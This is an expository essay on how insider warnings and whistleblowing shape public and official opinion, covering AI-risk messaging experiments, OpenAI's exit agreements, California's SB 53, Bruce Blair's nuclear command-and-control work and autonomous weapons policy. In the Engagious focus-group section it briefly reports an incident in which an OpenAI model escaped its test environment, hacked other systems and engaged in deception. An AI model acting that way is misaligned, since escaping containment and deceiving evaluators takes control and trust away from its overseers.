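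In the Kotcher experiment, a scientist could campaign for limits on coal plants without losing credibility, but lost some by backing a less popular remedy. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) varied both the topic and how controversial the scientist's solution was. Proposing a solution sometimes raised credibility and in one case lowered it, and much depended on whether people thought the scientist wanted to serve the public or to persuade it. One Facebook post is a mild test compared with years of television interviews. Simon Donner, a climate scientist, warned in his commentary on the Kotcher experiment, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), that its results did not mean scientists could say anything they liked.

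### Who gives the warning about AI

The messenger mattered less in the recent AI experiments. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read either nothing or a positive or negative text about AI's effect on the environment, delivered by a scientist or a journalist. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative text lowered people's view of AI's environmental effect by about 29 points, and the positive text raised it by about 21. The negative text also increased support for regulating AI companies by about 5 points. Whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the text affected only one of the many outcomes, a preference for AI-enabled fridges.

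*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) provides similar evidence. Its 1,601 American participants read an AI-written message on a policy question, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes, but some believed that a human policy expert had written it. The label made no difference to how persuasive the message was.

The two experiments are weak tests of the argument that personal sacrifice makes a speaker more credible. The journalist in the environmental experiment was reporting scientists' findings, so both messengers relied on the same expertise, and neither had an obvious reason to lie. Readers also can't infer a speaker's motive from the label "policy expert". Napolitano's prison sentence made his words more persuasive, but nothing comparable distinguished the speakers in either experiment.

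*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and randomly assigned each of them one of four short readings. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, an academic; Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems; and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. The fourth was a *Wired* article that did not mention catastrophe. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the change was small enough to be due to chance. The experts found Russell's text the most convincing. One respondent complained that one reading offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

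Field's result does not show that an ex-employee is less persuasive than a professor, because the texts differed in argument as well as author. Joy's essay, for example, was mostly about other technologies. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and 87 of those 111 got past the reading. That leaves roughly 20 people per text, so only a very large effect would have shown up.

Experts may also be the hardest audience to persuade. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book, argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and in March 2026 Harvard hosted a public event about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who answered the same questions before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 50% to 70%. Among attendees who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their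 estimates and nobody lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The size of the overall shift means little because there was no comparison group and the audience chose to come, but the gap between newcomers and experts suggests that warnings work best on people who have not yet heard the objections.

In the summer of 2026 the research firm Engagious tested whether warnings from company heads persuade people. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes its focus groups of conservative and liberal Americans, who turned a dial to record their reactions as they listened. In the first round, in July, they heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

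For the August round, Engagious replaced the three men with an account of a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The danger had seemed like guesswork in July, but both groups now found it believable.

The focus groups were small, and their members were not randomly assigned to scripts. Engagious had also rewritten other parts of the message between rounds, so the incident may not fully explain the result. Even so, the result fits the probability example, because listeners can discount a chief executive's warning by imagining a motive for it, but they cannot discount an event that way.

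None of these studies compares an insider who has made a personal sacrifice to speak out with an outsider making the same argument. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) used a news report about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of AI's dangers, but participants read it alongside an overview of catastrophic risks, so the study can't show whether the resignation added anything. The claim that such sacrifices make warnings about AI more persuasive therefore still rests on older experiments about criminals and polluters.

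### Arguments about autonomous weapons

In 2013 Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans to see whether they disliked autonomous weapons as much as Human Rights Watch said they did. A majority opposed the weapons, and so did a majority of the military personnel in the sample. Campaigners cared about this because the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war, appeals to "the dictates of public conscience" to protect people in situations that no treaty covers. Widespread revulsion could therefore support a claim that the weapons were already unlawful.

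In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz, then an academic, tested how firm public opposition to autonomous weapons was. He asked some people about the weapons without context and gave others a military scenario. In some scenarios the weapons were more effective than the alternatives or would protect American troops, and in others they were no more effective. Most people asked without context opposed the weapons, as Carpenter had found, but support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary.

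In *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter objected that Horowitz's scenarios all favoured the weapons, and that asking whether a weapon is useful does not measure whether people think it is right. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He had tested whether context changed opinions, and found that it did. He conceded that he had not described weapons that were definitely worse than the alternatives, and said this was because Carpenter had already shown that people were opposed.

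Carpenter and Horowitz were answering different questions. Carpenter measured what people think before anyone has tried to persuade them, which is closer to what the Martens Clause is about. Horowitz's method is a better guide to politics, since a government that wants such weapons will tell the public that they save soldiers' lives. But his experiment shows only that one side's arguments work. In 2024, Stop Killer Robots was warning that such technology dehumanises its targets by reducing them to "data points" (Lushenko 2025, *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*). Horowitz suggested testing moral arguments of that kind against military ones.

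Horowitz used what he called a convenience sample, so the exact level of support he found is also unreliable. His finding on whether context changes opinion is more reliable, because he assigned the scenarios at random.

Kevin Young and Carpenter tested whether images from films turn people against autonomous weapons, as both the critics of alarmist language and the campaigners who chose the name "killer robots" assumed. In their 2018 experiment, which they summarise for the politics site Good Authority, people who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to the weapons. Reminding people of science fiction had little effect on opinion across the whole sample. Viewing habits were not randomly assigned, so people who already distrust machines may seek out such films. Either way, the name probably did more to attract press coverage than to change minds.

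Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka designed a 2022 experiment to test whether people object to autonomy itself, a question that arguments about usefulness leave open. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's *Autonomous Weapons and Ethical Judgments*, they described military strikes that killed civilians, varied how autonomous the weapon was, and asked people whether they approved, how ethical the strike was and who was to blame for the deaths. The separate question about blame matters because people might accept a strike and still want someone held responsible, and Human Rights Watch had argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a robot's crimes.

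Experiments in this field have mostly used American respondents and often "terrorist" targets, which may inflate approval. PRCP's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a new experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, which the same three researchers and Anja Dahlmann ran because of these limits. They varied the type of enemy and the risk that the weapon would misidentify its target. Insiders have an advantage over campaigners in arguing about the risk of mistakes, since test records are usually secret.

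### Extinction and present harms

Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2023 that warnings of human extinction distract people from harm AI is already doing. If they are right, the insiders and academics who signed the statement on extinction were undermining campaigns on bias, fraud and surveillance.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first and third used only Americans, and the second split its sample between Americans and Britons. Participants saw five AI headlines with their opening lines, about either catastrophe, present harms or benefits, except for a control group that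 saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ.

The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, that concern rose slightly. In the second, readers of those headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

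This is good evidence that individuals can worry about present harms and catastrophe at once. It is weaker evidence about institutions because, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, regulators' attention and research money are limited, whereas a survey participant can rate both dangers as highly as they like. Participants also rated the impact of a catastrophe about the same as that of present harms, which suggests that they did not take the catastrophe questions quite literally.

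Present harms seem to be the better recruiting argument. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that those about jobs and the effects on children did better than those about extinction. They think people avoid thoughts of death and have trouble picturing themselves in an extinction scenario. Several of them work for organisations that run public campaigns, so they had a practical interest in the result, but probably no stake in which message did best.

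Engagious advises campaigners to begin with present problems and then move to future ones. In its first round, participants supported all six proposed rules, including government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and an emergency off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives preferred such specific measures to "more regulation" in general. A campaign for those rules may not need to persuade people that AI could cause extinction, but a campaign to halt AI development would, because people would not accept a halt just to protect jobs or children's homework.

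### Experiments on officials

Nearly all these experiments measure what members of the public say minutes after reading something, usually without an opposing argument. Officials hear from many sides over months and must consider budgets and superiors. They can also make enemies through their decisions, while survey respondents risk nothing by giving an opinion. Too few people write nuclear war plans or approve autonomous weapons for an experiment of this kind, so documents and dates remain the main evidence about them.

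Public opinion does reach some officials. In *Public opinion and decisions about military force in democracies*, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo gave members of the Israeli parliament a crisis scenario and randomly varied what they were told about public opinion. Members were more willing to use force when told that the public favoured it. Lin-Greenberg's *Soldiers, Pollsters, and International Crises* (2022) found that public opposition also made military officers, who are not elected, warier of recommending force. A campaign that changes public opinion can therefore influence advice inside government without meeting officials. But both experiments concerned visible crises, and the effect may be weaker for the wording of a weapons directive, which few voters follow.

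*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023) reports an experiment in which researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some offices received a story about AI, some received expert information, and the rest received background on the think tank. The stories drew as much engagement as the expert information. In both parties, messages about ethical harm also engaged legislators as much as messages about economic competition, according to the researchers in LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024).

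That result should encourage outside critics, who usually have more stories than data. But all the emails came from the same organisation, so the study cannot show whether an insider would have done better. It also measured only attention, and an office that clicks on a link about AI may still oppose regulating it.

Adam Zelizer tested whether briefings influence legislators by working inside a legislature. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he describes joining the staff of a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest, in a Southern state. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and met about 75 legislators, briefing each on four bills chosen at random. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, found that the briefings changed which bills they supported. He came on behalf of colleagues the legislators already knew,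 not as a lobbyist or campaigner, and an outside critic with the same facts might not have got the meetings.

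## What insiders know and whether they may say it

A missile officer has read the launch checklist and an AI engineer has seen the tests that a model failed, but outside critics see neither unless someone shows them. Officials often lack this information too. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis of a bill to protect AI company employees, most government bodies lack the expertise to evaluate the largest models without inside information.

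Three things stop insiders from passing on what they know. Governments classify information, and an official who reveals it can go to prison. Companies have staff promise silence in their contracts. Employees who would break no rule by speaking may still fear losing their jobs or never finding another in the same industry.

These restrictions limit what insiders can disclose more than what opinions they can give. Other people can check a disclosure about something that already exists or has happened, such as the setting of a lock or a clause in a contract. Nobody can check an opinion about the future, such as a forecast that AI will escape human control, in time for the answer to be useful. A retired general can usually call the nuclear war plan reckless but cannot publish the plan, so the public hears the conclusion without the evidence.

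### A report its author could not read

From 1982 to 1985, Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, directed a study of nuclear command and control at the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions. Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures and equipment a government uses to launch its nuclear weapons or hold them back. The study examined "decapitation", a surprise Soviet strike that would destroy the command system before the president could order retaliation.

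The office sent Blair's draft to the Pentagon for a classification review. In *Bruce Blair*, a memorial lecture, his former collaborator, the physicist Frank von Hippel (2023), recalled that the Pentagon "rushed a team over to seize all the copies". Time's *Dangerous Document* quotes a senior officer who called the study "the single most dangerous document I have ever seen". It reports that officials moved the study to a classification level reserved for the most sensitive parts of the nuclear war plan, which only the president and a few top defence officials could see. Blair could no longer read his own work, despite his top-secret clearance.

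Time reported that an official burned the copies of the study in an incinerator at the offices of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but according to the National Park Service's short biography *Bruce Blair*, the Pentagon shredded them. The Simons Foundation's *Bruce G. Blair, PhD (1947-2020)* reports that the committees that had commissioned the study could not read it. Historians at the National Security Archive have never been able to find a copy.

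A Los Angeles Times editorial, *Panic at the Pentagon*, objected that the Soviet Union already knew the main conclusion, because Blair and others had published it in less detail. Blair's unclassified 1985 book, *Strategic Command and Control*, argued that weak communications could prevent the United States from retaliating and might therefore tempt the Soviet Union to strike first. The Pentagon could reasonably reply that a general argument that the system is fragile is little use to an attacker, while a detailed account of which links would fail first could be very useful. That would justify keeping the draft from the public, but it is a much weaker reason for keeping it from members of Congress, who could have read it under guard.

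Defence officials knew about the problem before Blair studied it. A Pentagon report from mid-1981, since declassified, concluded that a submarine-launched attack could hit the command system about three and a half minutes after the first missile broke the surface. No combination of equipment and procedures could assess the warning, get a decision and send out the order in that time. The National Security Archive thinks this finding was an important motive for the Reagan administration's improvements to nuclear communications. Blair began his study a year later, so he can't have prompted them. But the seizure deprived Congress of an assessment by someone outside the department that ran the system and wanted money to repair it.

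The affair probably helped Blair's reputation, because it left little doubt that he knew things the Pentagon wanted to hide. Von Hippel compares the effect to the cachet that the label "Banned in Boston" once gave films. Blair's background also got him information from other insiders. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he went to Moscow, where Valery Yarynich, a command and control expert from the Soviet General Staff, told him about Dead Hand, a system that would launch the Soviet missiles if sensors confirmed nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the leadership had gone silent. Blair described it in the *New York Times* in 1993.

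### The launch code of eight zeros

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Robert McNamara believed he had put such locks on the Minuteman missiles when he was defence secretary. In January 2004 Blair told him that the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missile force, had set the combination to eight zeros and that every crew knew it. According to *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004), McNamara replied that he was "absolutely shocked and outraged" and asked who had authorised it.

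According to Blair, commanders worried less about an unauthorised launch than about a lock that might delay an authorised one. His checklist in the early 1970s required crews to check that every digit on the lock was set to zero.

The claim drew little official attention until the press took it up again in 2013. The House Armed Services Committee then asked the Air Force whether it was true. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), the Air Force replied that no one had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman missile, and named Blair as the source of the error.

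Blair (2015) answered with Air Force documents. An unclassified technical manual in force in 1973 listed 00000000 as the setting for the code switches "under normal conditions", and the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. Unlock codes first appear in the manual of March 1978. Between those dates, the Strategic Air Command replaced the panels with ones that required a code sent from outside with the launch order. Blair accused the Air Force of describing the new panel to Congress as though crews had used it throughout the 1970s.

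The evidence largely supports Blair. The Strategic Air Command's declassified official history for 1977 describes a plan to end the launch centres' "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from them. The Command had no reason to help Blair, yet its history confirms that crews had everything they needed to unlock the missiles. The history does not give the digits, so the claim that they were all zeros depends on the manual and on what Blair and other former crew members remember. As HuffPost pointed out, crews still had to open safes, verify the order and turn their keys together to launch. But the lock that McNamara thought he had added gave no protection beyond those steps.

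Blair's column also implies that he prompted the activation of the locks. After leaving the Air Force in 1974, he wrote to it about the risk of terrorists seizing a launch centre, then approached it through members of Congress, and in 1977 he co-wrote an article urging it to activate the locks. The column's next sentence is "The locks were activated in 1977." The timing fits, but by Blair's own later account, the Strategic Air Command activated them because it wanted to save money by cutting the number of crews. That meant letting one of the two officers on duty sleep, so it needed a technical safeguard to make up for having only one awake. The 1977 history gives the same explanation, so Blair's letters probably had little to do with the change.

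### OpenAI's exit agreements

When several prominent employees left OpenAI in May 2024, hardly any of them would talk about it. The news site Vox reported on 17 May that this was because OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and even admitting that the agreement existed would break it (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, which for many were worth millions of dollars.

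Further Vox reporting, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, described how OpenAI pressured departing employees to sign its papers, which most of them did. In two cases the papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one person declined and sought legal advice, the company told him it might stop him selling his shares.

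Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2022, refused so that he would stay free to criticise the company. Time puts the equity at stake at about $2 million, and Kokotajlo estimated it at 85% or more of his family's net worth. His refusal was a costly signal in the strict sense, because he expected to lose the money when he refused.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised the day after the first article. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* recounts that Vox then published documents signed by senior executives. According to Business Insider, Altman had signed incorporation papers in April 2023 that gave the company holding the equity wide power over employees' shares. His signature shows that he approved the papers, but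 chief executives sign many documents without reading them closely.

The dispute reached a court in April 2025, when twelve former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, Fortune (2025) reported. Markov by then worked for Anthropic, a competitor, so readers have reason for caution, but a false declaration to a federal court can be a crime.

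The company gave way on 23 May 2024, six days after the first article. In a message quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it told former staff that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from the promise not to criticise it, except, according to Quartz, where the company had made the same promise in return. This is among the clearest cases of cause and effect in the AI field, because the practice had gone on quietly until someone published the documents, and Altman's apology was about the clause that Vox had described.

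The release did not affect the confidentiality agreements that employees had signed when they joined. Kokotajlo said he was still bound by his. Former staff could now call OpenAI reckless, but often could not disclose what they had seen that made them think so.

### The Right to Warn letter and the Senate hearing

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six withheld their names, including everyone who still worked at OpenAI. They argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that ordinary whistleblower law is not enough because it mainly covers illegal acts, while nobody had yet regulated many of the dangers that worried them. They asked the companies to accept four principles:

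- A company should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
- It should set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
- It should support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can voice concerns about risk publicly as long as they protect trade secrets.
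- It should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had conceded much of the first demand twelve days earlier. The last demand goes furthest, because it is the only one that would let employees disclose confidential information to the public.

Journalists who expected revelations found few. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo's one specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. The newsletter suggested that the signatories' agreements might explain why the charges seemed thin. That is plausible, but the charges would also seem thin if the signatories had little to reveal, and an outsider cannot tell which explanation is right. Kokotajlo made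 a claim that was easier to check that August, when *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported him saying that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months.

On 17 September 2024 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley heard testimony from four insiders. William Saunders had resigned from OpenAI's safety staff that February and signed the June letter. Helen Toner had sat on OpenAI's board, Margaret Mitchell had helped lead Google's AI ethics team, and David Evan Harris had worked on responsible AI at Meta. Much of their testimony concerned what happens to people who speak out. According to the San Francisco Public Press, a non-profit newsroom, Saunders described an exit agreement that required departing employees to stop criticising the company "and not tell anybody that you'd signed". Mitchell described a lone employee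 facing a rich company whose lawyers would exploit the smallest wrong move.

Google had fired Mitchell in 2021 after she protested the departure of a colleague, Timnit Gebru, who had co-written a paper critical of large language models. Google said Mitchell had broken its code of conduct and security rules. Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI dismissed him partly because he sent its board a memo about poor security, while OpenAI said it dismissed him for leaking. Cases like these are hard to judge from outside because an employee who gathers evidence of a danger has usually handled confidential material, so the employer has a real rule to cite.

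### What the law protects

California already barred employers from punishing staff who report a violation of law, but this does little for someone who sees a danger that no law forbids. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was meant to fill that gap for frontier AI. It also includes other provisions on safety and transparency.

The early drafts were broad. The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in April 2025 protected reports that a developer was creating a "critical risk" or had misled people about how it managed one. It also helped employees when motives were disputed. Once an employee showed that the report had contributed to a punishment, the company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. The sponsors told the committee that engineers were likely to notice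 dangers first, but that contracts might stop them from reporting those dangers.

Between 2 and 5 September, lawmakers rewrote dozens of lines. The law that emerged covers fewer people than comparable rules elsewhere.

| Law or bill | Who it covers | What they may report |
|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | Any employee | A violation of law |
| SB 53, early drafts | Employees, contractors, board members and officers | A critical risk, or misleading statements about one |
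| SB 53 as enacted | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act |
| Federal aviation, motor vehicle and rail laws | Employees and contractors | Any safety hazard or violation of law |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |

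The new definition of who qualifies excludes thousands of junior staff, as well as freelancers and outside partners, although contractors often outnumber employees in the industry. It also doesn't protect an engineer on another team who comes across a danger by accident. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, called the narrowing "concerning". The law protects salary and benefits, the San Francisco Public Press found, but not equity, which OpenAI had used as leverage. It also exempts harm from lawful federal activity, which may matter as the armed forces buy more AI.

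Critics go further and call the protection an illusion because, as they read it, harm must usually have happened before a report counts. The exception is a predicted catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Tracy Rosenberg of the privacy group Oakland Privacy said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to qualify. This seems too harsh, since the enacted text requires only reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose such a danger, not proof. In Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a joint letter to congressional leaders, whistleblower groups praised SB 53 for covering catastrophic risks even where a company has broken no law. The final version also lowered the casualty threshold from 100. The critics' complaint about who qualifies is much stronger, as is the objection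 that someone who expects a product to injure ten people must rely on the older law and find a violation.

The companies' case against wider protection is known mostly second-hand. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, said that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about trade secrets, bad publicity and the number of people who might use the protection unfairly. Gandhi took those concerns seriously. The worry about trade secrets is reasonable, because an employee who dislikes a product could give design details to outsiders and claim to be acting for safety. But SB 53 protects only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with power over the problem. Secrets are much safer with them than with a newspaper, so the trade-secret argument is weaker against SB 53 than it would be against a law that protected leaks.

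There is reason to suspect that the companies caused the September changes, but it's hard to show. The changes closely match what the companies reportedly wanted, and letters on file confirm that opponents objected strongly to the early whistleblower terms. But Wiener said he could not recall the details of the late amendments, his office would not name the people involved, and the legislature withheld any direct correspondence.

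There is no equivalent federal law. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect people who report safety concerns and security vulnerabilities as well as violations. Congress had not passed it when the whistleblower groups wrote their letter in December 2025, and it still appears not to have passed as of late 2026. The letter's signatories, including Kokotajlo and Markov, supported the bill but refused in advance to accept it in exchange for a federal ban on state AI laws. They reasoned that much whistleblower law protects reports of violations, so the right to report breaches of state AI rules would be useless if Congress wiped out those rules.

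### Facts, forecasts and the officials who heard them

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months and wrote on X that the people building AI believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had more than 115 million views within days. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners later.

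Coxon's warning was almost entirely an opinion about the future, and SB 53 would not have protected it. The law covers reports to officials and managers, but he addressed the public, and he described no specific danger in what the company was doing. An employee who had the same fear and could show the attorney general a failed safety test would be in a much better position, provided that the employee's job included safety. The law therefore protects some forecasts, but only when an insider can support them with facts.

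Officials have also responded differently to insiders' forecasts and to the facts they disclose. Forecasts have led to speeches and meetings, as the 2023 statement on extinction did. Facts have more often led to demands that someone explain or change a particular practice. The House committee questioned the Air Force about a code, and California legislators wrote rules about silencing employees after former staff described how companies did it. When leaked guidelines showed in August 2025 that Meta allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, Hawley announced an investigation within days. These cases are few, and facts about a contract or a guideline are easier to act on than fears about machines that do not yet exist.

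Most of these facts reached officials through the press. Vox published OpenAI's agreements, and Meta's guidelines leaked to journalists. The committee took up the all-zero launch codes only after news reports, nearly ten years after Blair's column. Blair did use the proper channel for his study for Congress, but the Pentagon seized it.

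## Advice from inside government on nuclear launch and autonomous weapons

Officials can warn their superiors in a memorandum without breaking secrecy rules or going to the press. Such advice led to coded locks on American nuclear weapons in Europe in the 1960s and to the Pentagon's 2012 rules on autonomous weapons. It has failed for more than forty years to end launch-on-warning, although those who doubted the policy have included a White House staff officer, a former commander of the strategic forces and two future presidents.

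### Locks on the weapons in Europe

In *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (1958), Fred Iklé proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves and adding more sensors to keep a warhead from firing in the wrong circumstances. He was then an analyst at RAND, a research corporation that worked mainly for the Air Force, and he later criticized launch-under-attack in the press.

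In late 1960, members of a congressional committee toured 15 installations in eight countries to inspect American nuclear weapons. American law required the United States to keep possession of its warheads until war broke out, but some of the bombs were already on allied aircraft on the runway, ready to take off. In a much-repeated story from the trip, a visitor asked a lone American sentry what he would do if an allied pilot took off without permission. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a physicist advising the committee, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

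Agnew proposed an electronic device whose master control Americans would hold. At a closed hearing, the committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, recalled that it had found only "a token custody" and feared sabotage, seizure or a "Colonel's Revolt" in an unstable allied country (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962). After the trip, the committee took the idea to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the weapons laboratories, and engineers there began building the locks.

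After visiting the laboratories, General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, reported in *Work Being Done on the Permissive Link* (1962) that the scientists developing locks for nuclear weapons were acting on their own initiative and had set their own objectives. Sandia had a simple combination lock for the Jupiter missiles in Europe, which would cause a delay of two to four hours for an intruder who could take a warhead apart. Livermore wanted a lock that would also defeat tampering, but this lock needed several more years of work and would not fit existing weapons.

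OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, a reprint of research notes on the declassified files, describes a paper from mid-1961 in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff found the existing arrangements for controlling nuclear weapons satisfactory. The paper left John Pender, a State Department lawyer, with the feeling that units in the field would use their weapons when they saw fit, without waiting for the president. But Pender was not fully convinced by locks either. He thought a lock could not stop an ally from seizing a weapon, though it would probably remove the main reason for doing so.

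The strongest military objection was about communications. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Holifield's committee that locks were useful in some places, but that if a nuclear explosion destroyed the headquarters responsible for sending the code, American troops would be left with weapons they could not fire. Specialists call this the always-never dilemma. *Understanding Cyber Conflict* explains that political leaders want nuclear weapons to always work when ordered and never work otherwise, but measures that help with one demand often make the other harder to meet.

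Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to review the options. Wiesner's memorandum of 29 May 1962, which Kennedy attached to his order, survives in The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). Wiesner set out four things a lock might do, from easiest to hardest:

- stop a single deranged person from setting off a weapon
- satisfy the legal and political requirements of American control
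- prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in combat
- make a weapon useless to a group or government that seized it by force

He thought that existing safeguards already met part of the first aim and that nobody could fully meet the last without a device that destroyed the weapon if someone tried to bypass the lock. The equipment then available would still be "probably decisive" against a deranged individual and would deter misuse by troops.

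Wiesner also answered the worry about communications, arguing that any level of command could hold the combination. If necessary, headquarters could release it to the American custodian beside the weapon. The weapon would then be as ready to fire as one without a lock. The military would lose readiness only to the extent that the president chose to keep the combination at a higher level.

His cheapest option cost about $3 million and covered the Jupiter missiles and the bombs on allied alert aircraft. The broadest, which Kennedy chose on 6 June 1962, cost about $23 million and also covered American weapons, including those on carrier aircraft in European waters.

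That was more than the committee had wanted. Holifield complained that locks on weapons held only by American forces, especially aboard ships, might cause needless delay, and Lemnitzer agreed. The committee drew attention to the danger, but Kennedy and Wiesner decided how widely the locks would be used.

The records support giving the committee much of the credit. Its report had reached the president by February 1961. The Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM List*, an index of Kennedy's national security orders, includes one from 6 April 1961 on protecting weapons in NATO Europe against unauthorised use. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy also stopped sending more nuclear weapons to the allies until planning for the locks was under way. Iklé's study predated the committee's report, but nothing in these records connects it with the decision. The Berlin crisis brought further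 attention to the issue. In August 1961 Kennedy asked a task force under General Earle Partridge to look urgently at control of the weapons in Europe, and the group recommended giving the locks priority.

In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put the programme to fit locks to nuclear weapons in Europe ahead of nearly everything else. Five months later the Department of Defense's *Permissive Link for Minuteman* (1963) deferred any decision on locks for the long-range missiles at home until a feasibility report was ready. The Strategic Air Command eventually got locks for those missiles and set the codes to zeros. In 1974, when two NATO members fought each other, the defence secretary learned that many of the weapons in Europe still had no lock, and the military took two more years to finish installing them.

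### The directive on autonomous weapons

Paul Scharre served as an Army Ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan before becoming a civilian official in the Pentagon's policy office, where he led the group that drafted Directive 3000.09. The armed services were then publishing long-range plans for more autonomous machines, but no rule specified what engineers could build. The Air Force's 2009 drone plan left political and military leaders to settle the legal and ethical questions about letting machines decide to kill.

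Ashton Carter, the deputy defence secretary, signed the directive in November 2012. Its stated purpose was to reduce the chance and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on the wrong target. The Pentagon had seen such failures during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when highly automated Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. These accidents harm the army that owns the weapon as well as the victims, so officials had a military reason to want rules.

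A proposed weapon goes through the following steps:

1. Developers classify it. A semi-autonomous weapon follows the ordinary approval route.
2. Some weapons that choose their own targets also avoid special review. These include supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided they don't select people as targets, and systems that use non-lethal means such as jamming against equipment.
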